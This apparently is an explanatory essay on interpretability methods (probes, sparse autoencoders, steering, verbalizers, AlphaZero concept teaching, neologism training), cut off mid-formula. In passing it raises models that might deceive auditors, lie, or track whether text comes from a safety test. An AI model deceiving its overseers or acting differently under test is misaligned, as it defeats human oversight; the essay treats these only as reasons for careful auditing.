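# Whether interpretability should give people a model's own concepts or explanations in English

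## The question and the terms it needs

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a trained model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Engineers design how a neural network learns, but nobody writes the rules it ends up following, which are stored in billions of unlabeled numbers. Researchers disagree about what it would take to understand those rules. Some want tools that describe a model's inner states in plain English, while others want people to learn the distinctions the model draws, including those that no human word describes.

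An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a language model has just read a hotel review ending "The room was fine, I suppose", and at the last word one of its layers holds the numbers (4, 3, 2). (A real model holds thousands of numbers at that point.) A tool might translate this state as "the reviewer is mildly disappointed". Anyone can read that sentence, and it may be right. A researcher could instead search thousands of other texts for those that put the model in a similar state. Suppose these are lukewarm job references, polite rejection letters and weather forecasts that hedge about rain, but not angry complaints or scientific papers that hedge their conclusions. This group overlaps with both disappointment and hedging but matches neither. Someone who studied enough of these texts might learn to sort new ones the way the model does, yet still not find a phrase that describes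 the group.

### Activations, directions and features

The three numbers form an activation, the vector (list of numbers) that a model holds at one layer and one position while it processes text.

"Concept" is harder to define, and researchers use it in different senses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can recognise across contexts, and they add that it need not have a natural human description. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, use the word for a human-understandable description of a pattern that a model has learned. Taken literally, Feldhus and Kopf's definition rules out concepts that only a machine has, which settles the dispute by definition. In the broader sense, which leaves the dispute open,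 a concept is a distinction that a person or a model draws and uses, whether or not anybody has a name for it.

How would a concept sit in a list of numbers? The usual working assumption is that it corresponds to a direction. Suppose the half-disappointed, half-hedging distinction lies along φ = (0.8, 0.6, 0), a vector of length 1. Its strength in the activation h = (4, 3, 2) is then the dot product:

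φ · h = 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 2 = 5

No single number in the activation represents the concept. The first two both contribute to it and may also contribute to others, which is why researchers have largely stopped reading networks one neuron at a time. Barez and colleagues collect counterexamples to the idea that every concept is a direction, which they treat as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

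A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that detects one property from an activation. To build one, a researcher labels texts by whether they have the property, records the model's activations on them, and fits weights and a threshold that separate the two groups. If the fitted weights are φ and the threshold is 3, the hotel review scores 5, so the probe classifies the property as present. An activation of (1, 1, 6) scores 1.4, so the probe classifies the property as absent. A probe can detect only properties that researchers have labeled, and its success shows that the activation contains the information, not that the model uses it.

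A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without labels. Researchers train it to rebuild activations out of a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time. In its standard form the training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation, z lists how much of each dictionary direction goes into it, and λ sets the price of using more. Take a dictionary of four directions: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and φ. The SAE could rebuild (4, 3, 2) exactly from the three plain axes, in amounts 4, 3 and 2, which add up to 9. It could also use 5 of φ and 2 of the third axis, which add up to 7. The penalty favours the cheaper recipe, and so the SAE reports two active items, one of them the odd distinction that the model draws. Practitioners call these items features. A feature as it comes out of the SAE is still only an arrow with a strength, and a person or another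 model has to work out what it is an arrow for. (Barez and colleagues ask more of a feature: it must also have a causal bearing on the concept it goes with.)

Interventions test that causal bearing by changing an activation on purpose to see whether behaviour changes as an explanation predicts. Subtracting 5φ from the review's activation removes the concept and leaves (0, 0, 2). If the model was about to guess a three-star rating and now guesses four, the direction mattered to the guess. If nothing changes, either the model was not using that information or it keeps another copy elsewhere. Steering is an intervention that adds a direction. Adding 2φ to the original activation gives (5.6, 4.2, 2) and raises the concept's strength from 5 to 7. Successful steering is good evidence that the direction affects behaviour, but not proof that the behaviour depends on that direction alone. Barez and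 colleagues make this point about refusal, where one known direction can push a model towards or away from declining a request while other structures for refusal may remain unfound.

### Human concepts and machine concepts

Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, began with concepts that people already have. Users of her team's tool TCAV, which she described to Quanta Magazine (2019) as a "translator for humans", supply examples of a concept, such as pictures of striped things. The tool finds the matching direction inside an image classifier, and users can then ask how much stripes matter when the classifier recognises a zebra. They can't use this approach to study a concept they lack, because they can't supply examples of it.

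In a 2022 keynote, Kim introduced the distinction that has framed the argument since. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) reports that she described two overlapping spaces, one for what humans can represent (H) and one for what machines can (M). M∩H contains what both can represent, H−M what only humans can, and M−H what only machines can. Her example from M−H was move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators found the move very strange.

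A concept can be describable in principle and still belong to M−H in the sense that matters here, which is that people cannot yet recognise or use it. Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, compared M−H to the Korean word *jeong*, an affection short of love that only grows with time. An outsider can learn what the word means, but only by first learning a good deal about Korean culture. Kim also allowed that people could perhaps explain move 37 in retrospect, with pages of detail, but said they lack a way to generalise it to other positions. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, likewise concede that it may be possible to describe any machine concept in English, though the description may be long and cumbersome.

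The boundary between M−H and the overlap is also less clear than a drawing of two circles suggests. Hewitt and colleagues expect that many concepts that people and machines seem to share would turn out, on inspection, to differ. They cite a "sentiment neuron" that tracked the mood of text fairly well, and propose writing *sentiment* with a subscript M to remind readers that the model's version probably differs from the human one in systematic ways. If they are right, much of M−H consists of concepts close to human ones, and an English label for such a concept will look correct on most examples and fail on some.

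Nobody has measured the size of M−H. Hewitt and colleagues argue that systems which surpass people should widen this gap, rejecting the view that it closes by itself as models grow and master more of what people do. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a measurement by offering a way to detect missing concepts. The method looks for cases where the relations between known human concepts inside a model can't be made consistent using those concepts alone, and treats the contradiction as a sign of a missing concept. The paper reports detecting such cases in real language and vision tasks, which is some evidence that gaps exist but doesn't show how many there are.

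The size of M−H doesn't determine how important it is. Kim holds that a model's unexpected behaviour is likely to come from M−H, and that people might also find things worth learning there. Neither claim follows from the picture. Someone could accept that M−H is vast and still think that what an auditor needs to know, such as whether a model is lying, is well inside the overlap. Much of the disagreement about English explanations is about how important M−H is.

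### What counts as English, and what counts as direct access

People use "explanation in English" for at least three things, which fail in different ways. A self-report is text that the model writes about its own reasoning, during the task or afterwards. Feldhus and Kopf note that such explanations beat other methods on plausibility but are not guaranteed to be true. A feature label comes from outside the model. Typically, another language model reads the passages on which the feature is strongest and proposes a label such as "legal clauses", which describes a direction across many texts. A verbalizer is a language model trained to turn another model's activations into English, so its output describes one state on one occasion. An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions about an activation; a natural language autoencoder (NLA) pairs a verbalizer with a second model that must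 rebuild the activation from the text. These categories overlap somewhat. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a verbalizer that writes labels for SAE features directly from their directions.

Direct access means that a person grasps or handles the model's own concept without an English description standing in for it. The person may learn the concept from examples, as chess grandmasters did in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), where they saw positions and the moves that the program AlphaZero chose. They may also use a new word whose meaning the model has learned, read off a direction with a probe, or intervene on the direction and watch what happens. Direct access can still involve a lot of English. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model act as a tutor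 and talk a person towards a concept the person lacks. The talk is a means of learning, so this counts as direct access if the person ends up able to apply the concept.

Access to a model's own concepts is only relatively direct, though, because researchers reach them through methods that involve choices. Schut and colleagues found theirs with a mathematical search that assumed concepts are directions, then kept only those that another AI could learn and that did not already appear in human games. Researchers also choose the labels for a probe, the examples for a new word and the dictionary size of an SAE. Each choice can distort the result, as a bad translation can, so the results of direct access still need checking.

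### Four tests

The same questions apply to every method, whether or not its results are in English. Is the result true of the model? How much of the model does it cover? Can the intended reader use it? What resources does the method require?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it is true of what the model represents or computes, and plausible if it merely sounds right. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) treats faithfulness as central to the field's problems, because false but convincing explanations give people unwarranted confidence. A fluent claim that is not true of the thing explained is a confabulation. Explanations that are not in English can also be convincing but false. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly drove an image classifier's decision, look persuasive. But Kim recounts in her 2023 talk that the maps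 stayed virtually the same when she and her colleagues randomised a trained network's weights, which means the maps did not show what the network had learned.

"The reviewer is mildly disappointed" raises a similar suspicion, because anyone could have written it from the review without looking at the activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) raises this worry about verbalizers in general, because a summary of the conversation may be enough to pick out the right activation. A correct match therefore does not show access to anything beyond the transcript. Better evidence comes from interventions and from texts on which rival explanations make different predictions, such as the angry complaint in the hotel case. Barez and colleagues also ask for stability, since a feature that vanishes when a researcher retrains the SAE from a different random start is hard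 to call a fact about the model.

In the toy case, the concept direction covers all of (4, 3, 2) except (0, 0, 2). That remainder has a squared length of 4, out of a total of 29, so about 14 per cent is left uncovered. Barez and colleagues define a comparable measure of coverage over many inputs, taken around the average activation. A small remainder can still matter. If the third number tracked whether the text came from a safety test, an auditor would care more about the missing 14 per cent than about everything else.

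Barez and colleagues propose measuring an explanation's usefulness by how much more often people predict the model's behaviour correctly with it than without it. If readers correctly guess the model's star rating 60 times in 100 without the explanation and 75 times with it, its usefulness is 15 percentage points. The result depends on who the readers are, because an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be unclear to a doctor, and vice versa. Truth and usefulness can also conflict. The full arithmetic of a network is an exact record of what it does, but as Hewitt and colleagues observe, nobody regards having it as understanding. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes sceptics who think this is a general law, with faithful explanations growing more complex along with the models until they are of no use. He is not persuaded,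 because neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists keep studying systems that are neither closed nor deterministic. His argument gives a reason to keep trying, but it does not show that a faithful explanation will be short enough to read.

Cost covers computing, researchers' time and slower work, and for direct access it also includes the learner's time. An English sentence takes seconds to read, but its cost includes any hours spent making it trustworthy.

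### Who argues for what

Hewitt and colleagues argue most outspokenly for the model's own concepts and want people to coin words for them, while Schut and colleagues pursue the same goal through examples. Researchers who build labels and verbalizers favour English. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, report largely positive results for NLAs across four models. Critics of verbalizers do not necessarily favour direct access. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can identify an activation and still describe it wrongly, and *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that NLAs can pass their own round-trip test even when individual claims in the text are unfaithful. Kim and colleagues favour conversation as a way to learn machine concepts,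 but judge that inspecting a model's internals may suit high-stakes cases better, especially where the model might deceive. Barez and colleagues take no side on vocabulary, but note that most interpretability research has studied concepts people readily understand, and that concepts that matter to a model's computation but do not fit human categories remain underexplored.

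## Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

Move 37, in the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, surprised Lee but is hard to learn from. Kim observed that people can't generalise it to other positions. This is partly because a single example doesn't show which parts of the position mattered. Teaching the idea would require several positions where it applies and a way to check that a student can recognise it in new ones.

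Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the journal version of their 2023 preprint, describe an attempt to give people both a chess model's own concepts and explanations in English. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had already found that many human chess concepts nevertheless match patterns in its activations. Players had also studied its games and noticed habits, such as advancing the pawns at the edge of the board. Schut (2025), in her doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, objects that this still views the program through human ideas. The objection has some merit, but people can notice an unfamiliar habit, describe it in familiar words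 and learn something by adopting it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for ideas that nobody would have thought to look for.

### Finding a concept by comparing lines of play

AlphaZero picks its moves in two stages. Given a position, a neural network proposes moves and estimates which side will win. A search procedure then tries many continuations and picks the most promising line of play. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept explains the preference for this line over the inferior ones. The preferred line may have more of something good, such as active pieces, or less of something bad, such as the loss of a piece.

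To find a concept of which the preferred line has more, they look for a vector v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same depth in an inferior line. The dot product measures how strongly the concept is present, so the condition requires the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the inferior one at every depth. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v, favours a vector with few nonzero entries. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

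Suppose a preferred line gives the activations (3, 1, 2) and then (4, 2, 2), while an inferior line gives (1, 2, 2) and then (2, 1, 2). The first number is higher in the preferred line both times. The second is lower once and higher once, and the third never differs. The cheapest useful vector therefore puts all its weight on the first number. (Taken literally, the formula has an even cheaper solution, a vector of zeros, so a working version has to demand some minimum difference between the lines.)

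Many vectors would fit a single pair of lines, so the researchers also compare the preferred line with inferior lines that branch off from it at later moves. This makes it less likely that one vector mixes several ideas. They skip pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because the choice between those may have been arbitrary. The resulting concept unfolds over several moves. Schut compares this to noticing that a car is accelerating, which takes more than one snapshot, unlike seeing that it is on a highway.

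The researchers also had to choose which positions and layers to search. They took two versions of AlphaZero that differ by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, enough for the stronger one to score about 61 per cent against the weaker, and kept positions from AlphaZero's games where the two disagree about the best move. The best move in those positions should depend on things the program learned late in training. To choose layers, they counted how many independent directions the activations span in human games and in AlphaZero's own. At layer 19, near the end of the network, the counts were 7,857 for human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's. The raw positions showed no such gap (730 against 728), so a greater variety of positions in AlphaZero's games does not explain the difference. The researchers treat the extra 5 per cent as a rough sign that the program's games contain concepts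 that human games lack. This evidence is only suggestive, because a direction needed to describe a set of activations does not have to be a concept.

### Keeping what is teachable and new

Most vectors from this search are of little interest, because they either represent ideas that every strong player knows or fit only the position they came from.

The researchers first test whether another network can learn the concept. They collect positions where the concept's inequalities hold. As the student, they use the latest earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that picks the finished program's top move in fewer than 20 per cent of those positions, so it has learned chess but presumably not this concept. They train it to imitate the finished program on some of the positions and test it on the rest. As a control, they train another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removes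 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

For the concepts plotted in the article, the student learned far more from each concept's positions than from random ones. After fifty passes through a small set, it reached a level that takes self-play 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations. But it also improved more on random positions than the copy trained on random positions did. The concept's positions must therefore have partly taught good chess in general, and they could do the same for people who study them.

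The researchers then filter the concepts for novelty. They find the main directions along which AlphaZero's activations vary in grandmasters' games and in its own games, and try to rebuild each concept vector from the first k directions of each set. The novelty score is the error with the human directions minus the error with AlphaZero's. Take the vector φ = (0.8, 0.6, 0) from the hotel example and let k be 1. If the main human direction is (1, 0, 0), the best match misses φ by (0, 0.6, 0), a squared error of 0.36. If AlphaZero's main direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the squared error is about 0.08. The score is 0.28, so AlphaZero's direction rebuilds φ better than the human one does. A concept passes only if its score is positive for every k that the researchers try. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 in every 1,000 of the original vectors survived both filters.

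The novelty score measures what is missing from human games, which may differ from what players don't know. Schut and colleagues point out that people play to beat a particular opponent, who has limited time and energy, while AlphaZero plays for the best move. A grandmaster might know an idea but avoid it in games because it is too risky, and the filter would still count it as new.

### The trial

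Four of the world's best grandmasters, all current or former world title holders, took part. The researchers reasoned that only the strongest human players had much chance of learning concepts just beyond existing human knowledge of chess. Each player worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set.

In Phase 1, a player tried to solve four puzzles for each concept. Each puzzle was a position that satisfied the concept's inequalities, and its solution was AlphaZero's move. In Phase 2, the player saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's continuations. Phase 3 tested the player on new puzzles for the same concepts. Players wrote down their thinking in every phase. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to Phases 1 and 3 and never showed players labels for the concepts. They taught by example partly because generated descriptions can go wrong.

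One Phase 1 puzzle shows the difficulty the grandmasters faced. On White's ninth move, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, following the usual advice to bring pieces out and control the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5 instead. Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only difference is that Black's pawn is now on h6, so White seems to have gained nothing.

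The point of this appears four moves later. Black castles, and after exchanges in the centre White's queen stands on d4. A black knight jumps to g4, and White captures it with a pawn, although this lets a black bishop take the queen. White recaptures the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up a queen worth 9 points for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together, and has no immediate win. But the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and White stands better. Without a pawn on h6, White would be losing. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but it was unusual to provoke such a small weakness to make a long-term queen sacrifice work.

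In a very different-looking puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move to d2 and, five moves later, gives up a pawn directly in front of its king to open the position. The grandmaster missed the idea here too, but after seeing AlphaZero's analysis could explain that the queen move stopped a black knight from reaching e4, protected a pawn and prepared the later advance, "which is not natural".

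All four players solved a larger share of the puzzles after studying AlphaZero's continuations.

| Player | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Change in share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 points |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 points |

(The article gives 6 per cent for player 4, apparently because the calculation does not account for the missing puzzle in Phase 3.) The players called the ideas "clever" and "something new", and one described a solution as very nice but hard to spot.

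### How much the scores can support

The grandmasters solved eleven more puzzles after being taught AlphaZero's concepts, which is a small gain on which to base a large claim. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls that average 0.85 can't give one below about 0.32. The gain could still be as much as 2.7 standard errors above zero, which luck alone would rarely produce. A cruder test that ignores the size of the changes gives weaker evidence. If the ten scores that changed had each been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues present the result as a proof of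 concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger study.

Apart from luck, something other than the lesson may have caused the gain. Random assignment kept the Phase 3 puzzles from being systematically easier, but with four puzzles per concept, one test can still easily be harder than the other. The players may simply have warmed up. The article also raises the possibility that a run of strange solutions primed players to look for strange moves. It argues that grandmasters are harder to prime than weaker players because they routinely look for hidden ideas. That is plausible, but in the puzzle above the grandmaster chose the natural developing move. A player who merely learned to distrust natural moves could have gained a few points.

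The student network experiment controlled for this, but the trial with grandmasters did not. As a control, some grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions in Phase 2 before taking the same final test. That would have split an already tiny sample of four players into two groups. But because each player had a different set of concepts, the researchers could, without adding players, have also tested each one on another player's concepts before and after Phase 2. A gain on the studied concepts without a similar gain on the others would have been strong evidence that the player had learned something specific.

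Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. Schut and colleagues published the puzzles but withheld the players' individual answers for privacy, and AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary.

### Whether the players learned the concept

The Phase 3 puzzles were new, so the players can't have solved them by remembering moves. If the lesson caused the gain, the players applied something they had learned from one set of positions to another. It is less clear that they had learned AlphaZero's concept.

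Nobody could say exactly what concept lay behind the two puzzles above. The researchers describe it as using short-term tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to serve longer-term aims, often better-placed pieces. They add that this explanation may not capture it fully, and that what the two puzzles have in common is not immediately clear. A graph they fitted between AlphaZero's concepts and known human ones links this concept to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which gives a rough idea of it but doesn't define it. The player who studied the concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. The player may have partly grasped the concept, or grasped a simpler idea that overlaps with it.

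A test that included near misses could separate these possibilities. Every puzzle in Phase 3 was an example of a concept the player had studied, so the trial didn't test whether players could tell when a concept did not apply. Someone who has the concept of a weakness worth provoking should also recognise positions where playing the bishop to g5 would achieve nothing. The researchers could also have mixed puzzles from several concepts and asked players to sort them, to test the grouping directly.

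The trial also does not show that English would have failed, because no player received a written description of a concept. Schut and colleagues argue that any description in ordinary language will resemble existing concepts, because words are tied to old ideas, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. Other researchers have since taken up this suggestion by coining words. The grandmaster's comment on the queen move is some evidence against the argument, since it explains much of the move's purpose in ordinary chess English. But the comment doesn't give a rule for finding such moves elsewhere. A trial with a written-description group could have begun to test whether a better writer could supply one.

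### Interpretability as teaching

The study still suggests that we might expect an explanation to teach people new concepts. Most interpretability research tries to fit explanations to what people already understand, but here the researchers left AlphaZero's concepts as they were and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

Ayonrinde (2025), in the workshop paper *Position*, makes the general case for teaching people a model's own concepts. Ayonrinde argues that a good explanation must be faithful to the model, understandable to the person interpreting it and effectively communicated, but that work on models' internal mechanisms concentrates on faithfulness and gives too little attention to the other two. He proposes "concept enrichment", or using the model's own representations to teach the interpreter new and useful concepts. It has two forms, Pre-Explanation Learning and Mechanistic Socratic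 Explanation. Judging by their names, in the first a person might study the necessary concepts before receiving an explanation that relies on them, much as medical students learn anatomy before anyone explains a diagnosis to them. In the second, the person might reach the concepts through questions and answers.

If this is right, a reader baffled by an explanation may need a lesson to go with it, and simplifying the explanation until the reader follows could remove the part that was true. Interpretability would also have to be a two-way exchange, since a teacher has to find out what the student has misunderstood. The chess trial only partly met that standard, because players saw AlphaZero's continuations but could not ask why another move failed. Schut and colleagues suggest letting future players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero responds, which would let them test a guess about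 the concept and drop it if it proved wrong.

Teaching someone a model's concept takes far longer than having them read a sentence about it, and in the trial each of the top grandmasters could cover only three or four concepts. Teaching can also introduce errors, because a student can learn a simpler idea than the one intended and be just as sure of it. Ayonrinde is right that a faithful explanation achieves little if nobody understands it, but a lesson can teach successfully and still be unfaithful to the model. Researchers therefore need to test what the student learned as much as they need to test the claims in an English description.

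### Without a winning move

Schut and colleagues say that their methods could form a framework for other systems, but they did not try any. Teaching people a language model's concepts this way may be harder, because several steps depend on features of chess. AlphaZero's search supplies better and worse lines of play, ranked by the program's own estimate of who will win. A language model answering a letter has no comparable score. Researchers could ask people which of two answers is better, but human judgement would then shape a search for concepts that was meant to avoid it. Mathematics and programming are more promising, because a proof checker or tests can separate good attempts from bad ones.

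The novelty filter would be harder to apply to a language model. Comparing AlphaZero's games with human ones makes sense because AlphaZero never saw a human game, but a language model learns mostly from text that people wrote. One could compare the model's activations on human text with those on its own output, but a concept absent from the human sample might only be rare in human writing, or might come from a quirk of the model's style.

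The lack of a winning move matters less for checking whether a person has learned, because the grandmasters' scores measured agreement with AlphaZero, and researchers can measure agreement with a language model too. In the invented hotel example, learners would study texts that put the model in the half-disappointed, half-hedging state, then predict which new texts do the same. The new texts would include angry complaints and hedged scientific papers as near misses. A control group would study random texts, and another group would read only the label "mildly disappointed". If the learners beat both groups, they would have learned something about the model's concept that the label leaves out. Schut notes in passing that, for language models, the task used to show that someone has a concept could be as simple as communicating a fact.

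Grandmasters have a reason to want AlphaZero's concepts. AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, so a grandmaster who comes to agree with it has probably become a better player. By contrast, someone who learns to draw a language model's distinctions may only have learned to make the same mistakes. A scientist who hopes to gain new knowledge from a model would therefore need an outside check, such as an experiment or a proof. An auditor needs that check much less, because predicting where a model will go wrong is useful even if the concept behind the error is a bad one.

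## Inventing words for machine concepts

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts finished the trial without names for them. Chess players usually have words for their ideas, such as "fork" and "pin", which they developed over many games and arguments. Hewitt and colleagues think people who study AI need a similar vocabulary. Their February 2025 position paper treats understanding and controlling a model as a problem of communication between people and machines whose concepts differ, and proposes to solve it with new words, or neologisms. Some of these words would be used to teach a model human concepts it lacks, and others would let people refer to the model's own concepts.

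### Why coin a word

Hewitt and colleagues assume, without proving it, that people and machines have different concepts. If they are right, people need a short way to refer to a machine's concept before they understand it, much as astronomers name an object before they know what it is. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a name does not bring understanding by itself. They borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that learners progress on things they can't yet do alone but could do with help, and they recommend coining words for concepts within that range.

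Words that have lasted through years of use also encourage a useful level of detail. The full arithmetic of a network is too detailed for anyone to understand, while the remark that AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a better position is too general to help anyone predict or control its play. Nobody has a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, because nobody would use it twice, and people who had only words like "thing" could tell each other almost nothing. A word that a researcher has just trained hasn't been tested by use, and its level of detail depends on the examples the researcher picked.

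Hewitt and colleagues also hope that new words will reduce confirmation bias, here the tendency to find human ideas in a network because one went looking for them. Their label sentiment_M illustrates all of these benefits. Researchers can use it to refer to the sentiment neuron's concept without knowing exactly what that concept is, and can apply it to many texts without listing any arithmetic. The subscript is an easy and useful reminder that the concept may not be the human one, although it doesn't show where the two differ.

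A researcher who expects alien concepts may have the opposite bias and see them in noise. Hewitt and colleagues come close to this when they discuss saliency maps, which can look the same for a trained network and a random one. They suggest the maps may contain machine concepts that people and their measurements can't detect. That could be true, but without further evidence, any failed explanation could be excused in the same way.

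### Scale, maps and exact detail

Hewitt and colleagues argue that better models won't close the gap between people and machines. People still can't explain why changing one meaningless word in a prompt can completely change a response, and superhuman systems should widen the gap. This argument is mostly right. Language models that once struggled to write a coherent paragraph now write poems and code, and larger ones might learn the remaining human concepts. That would shrink H−M, the set of concepts that only people have, but a model could learn every human concept and still keep all of its own. However, superhuman performance doesn't guarantee new concepts, since a pocket calculator multiplies better than anyone without having any concept that people lack.

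Other researchers hope for an exhaustive map of a model's features and circuits, the groups of connected parts that carry out steps of its computation. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that this can scale to large models, and argue that even a complete map would not be enough. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm, without gaining a meaningful understanding of how it works. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI researchers. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not what they do as the worm moves, whereas researchers can record every activation in a model, change any of them and run the model again. The worm is better evidence for a weaker claim, that someone with a complete list of parts still has to work out what the parts do together and describe it in terms people can use.

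The most demanding objection is that an exact mechanistic account is the gold standard and abstraction only gets in the way. Hewitt and colleagues ask where the exactness should stop, since below the circuits there are individual units, then code, silicon and atoms. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects all abstraction, but few people do. Engineers who take a program apart also summarize what each part does. They want to be able to check each summary against the code, and there is no comparable way to check a new word for a machine concept. If an auditor needs to know whether a model behaves the same way in a rare case, a word for its usual behaviour may hide the detail that matters.

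### The case that English is enough

People often learn something new from a description that combines familiar words, without anyone coining a new one. On this view, nobody understands a concept that nobody can describe, and interpretability needs better ways of translating machine concepts into English.

Hewitt and colleagues concede that English may be able to describe any concept, but argue that the descriptions are too long. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse".

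This shows that new words are useful, but the paper's title makes a stronger claim. "Doomscroll", one of the paper's examples of a successful new word, is easy to define in one sentence of ordinary English. The definition explains the concept, and the word saves people from repeating the definition. If machine concepts can be defined this way too, someone who favours explanations in English can accept any number of new words as abbreviations.

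Inventing a word for a concept saves reading when the concept takes long to explain. Suppose each concept takes 150 words to describe, and an account of one decision mentions four concepts three times each. Spelling them out every time would take 1,800 words. With four new words, a reader could study 600 words of definitions once and then read a normal paragraph. A specialist who works with the same concepts every week should learn the words, but an auditor who meets each concept only once gains nothing, because they would have to read the definition first anyway.

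English is a more serious limitation if people can't recognise a thing from a correct description of it. A description of a friend's face can be accurate in every detail and still not help a stranger find him at a railway station, whereas a photograph would. If machine concepts are like faces in this way, people will need examples, and more careful English may add little. Hewitt and colleagues show that an English-only vocabulary would be cumbersome, but not that machine concepts are like this. Whether such a vocabulary would leave people unable to understand AI depends on what the concepts turn out to be like.

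### Training one word and freezing the rest

A language model turns each word of its input into an embedding, a vector that it looks up in a table. (Strictly, it does this for tokens, which can also be parts of words.) Hewitt and colleagues add a new word w to the table. They collect requests x that contain w, each with a chosen response y_c that fits the intended meaning and a rejected response y_r that does not. Training then solves

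minimise, over E_w alone, the average of L(x, y_c, y_r)

where E_w is the embedding of the new word and L is a loss that falls as the model comes to prefer the chosen responses. Let r_c be the change in the log-probability of the chosen response since training began, and r_r the same change for the rejected one. The loss is

L = −log σ(β(r_c − r_r)) − log σ(βr_c)

where σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, and β is 0.2. (This version follows Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. Hewitt and colleagues print one sign differently, apparently by mistake.)

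At the start both changes are 0 and the loss is 1.39. If the chosen response gains 2 and the rejected one loses 3, the loss falls to 0.83. If instead the chosen response loses 2 and the rejected one loses 7, the difference between them is still 5, so the part of the loss that compares them is the same. But the model is now less likely to write either response, and the term −log σ(βr_c) raises the total to 1.23. Hewitt and colleagues added this term because, in early runs, both responses became less likely and the model's writing got much worse.

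Training changes only E_w, and the model looks up E_w only when the prompt contains the new word. The researchers also prevent the model from writing the word. If a user leaves the word out, the model does the same calculation as before training and gives every possible response the same probability. Ordinary fine-tuning does not guarantee this. E_w is also small. It consisted of 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues used, while the lightweight fine-tuning they compared it with trained 3.4 million.

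### Length, variety and what Gemma calls good

The position paper tries the method on Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. Two of the three experiments teach the model a human concept.

In one experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for responses of 400 to 600 words or 600 to 1,000 words. It never met either constraint when the request was in ordinary English. Asked for a tiramisu recipe of 600 to 1,000 words, it fell 344 words short. The researchers then trained a new word to replace "ensure" in "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words", using 700 instructions and responses of the right length from a stronger model. With the new word, many more of Gemma's responses met the constraints. The new tiramisu recipe met its constraint too, but it warned against using too little powdered sugar, which wasn't among its ingredients. The new word made Gemma better at complying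 with a request that was already clear in English.

Another word was meant to make responses more varied. For the training pairs, a stronger model answered the same question several times, seeing its earlier answers and trying to give a different one each time. The newest answer was the chosen response and the one before it was the rejected response. The researchers then tested the word on a different task, in which Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. A guesser who picks at random misses the right number with probability 8/9 each time, so the chance of finding it within n guesses is

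1 − (8/9)ⁿ

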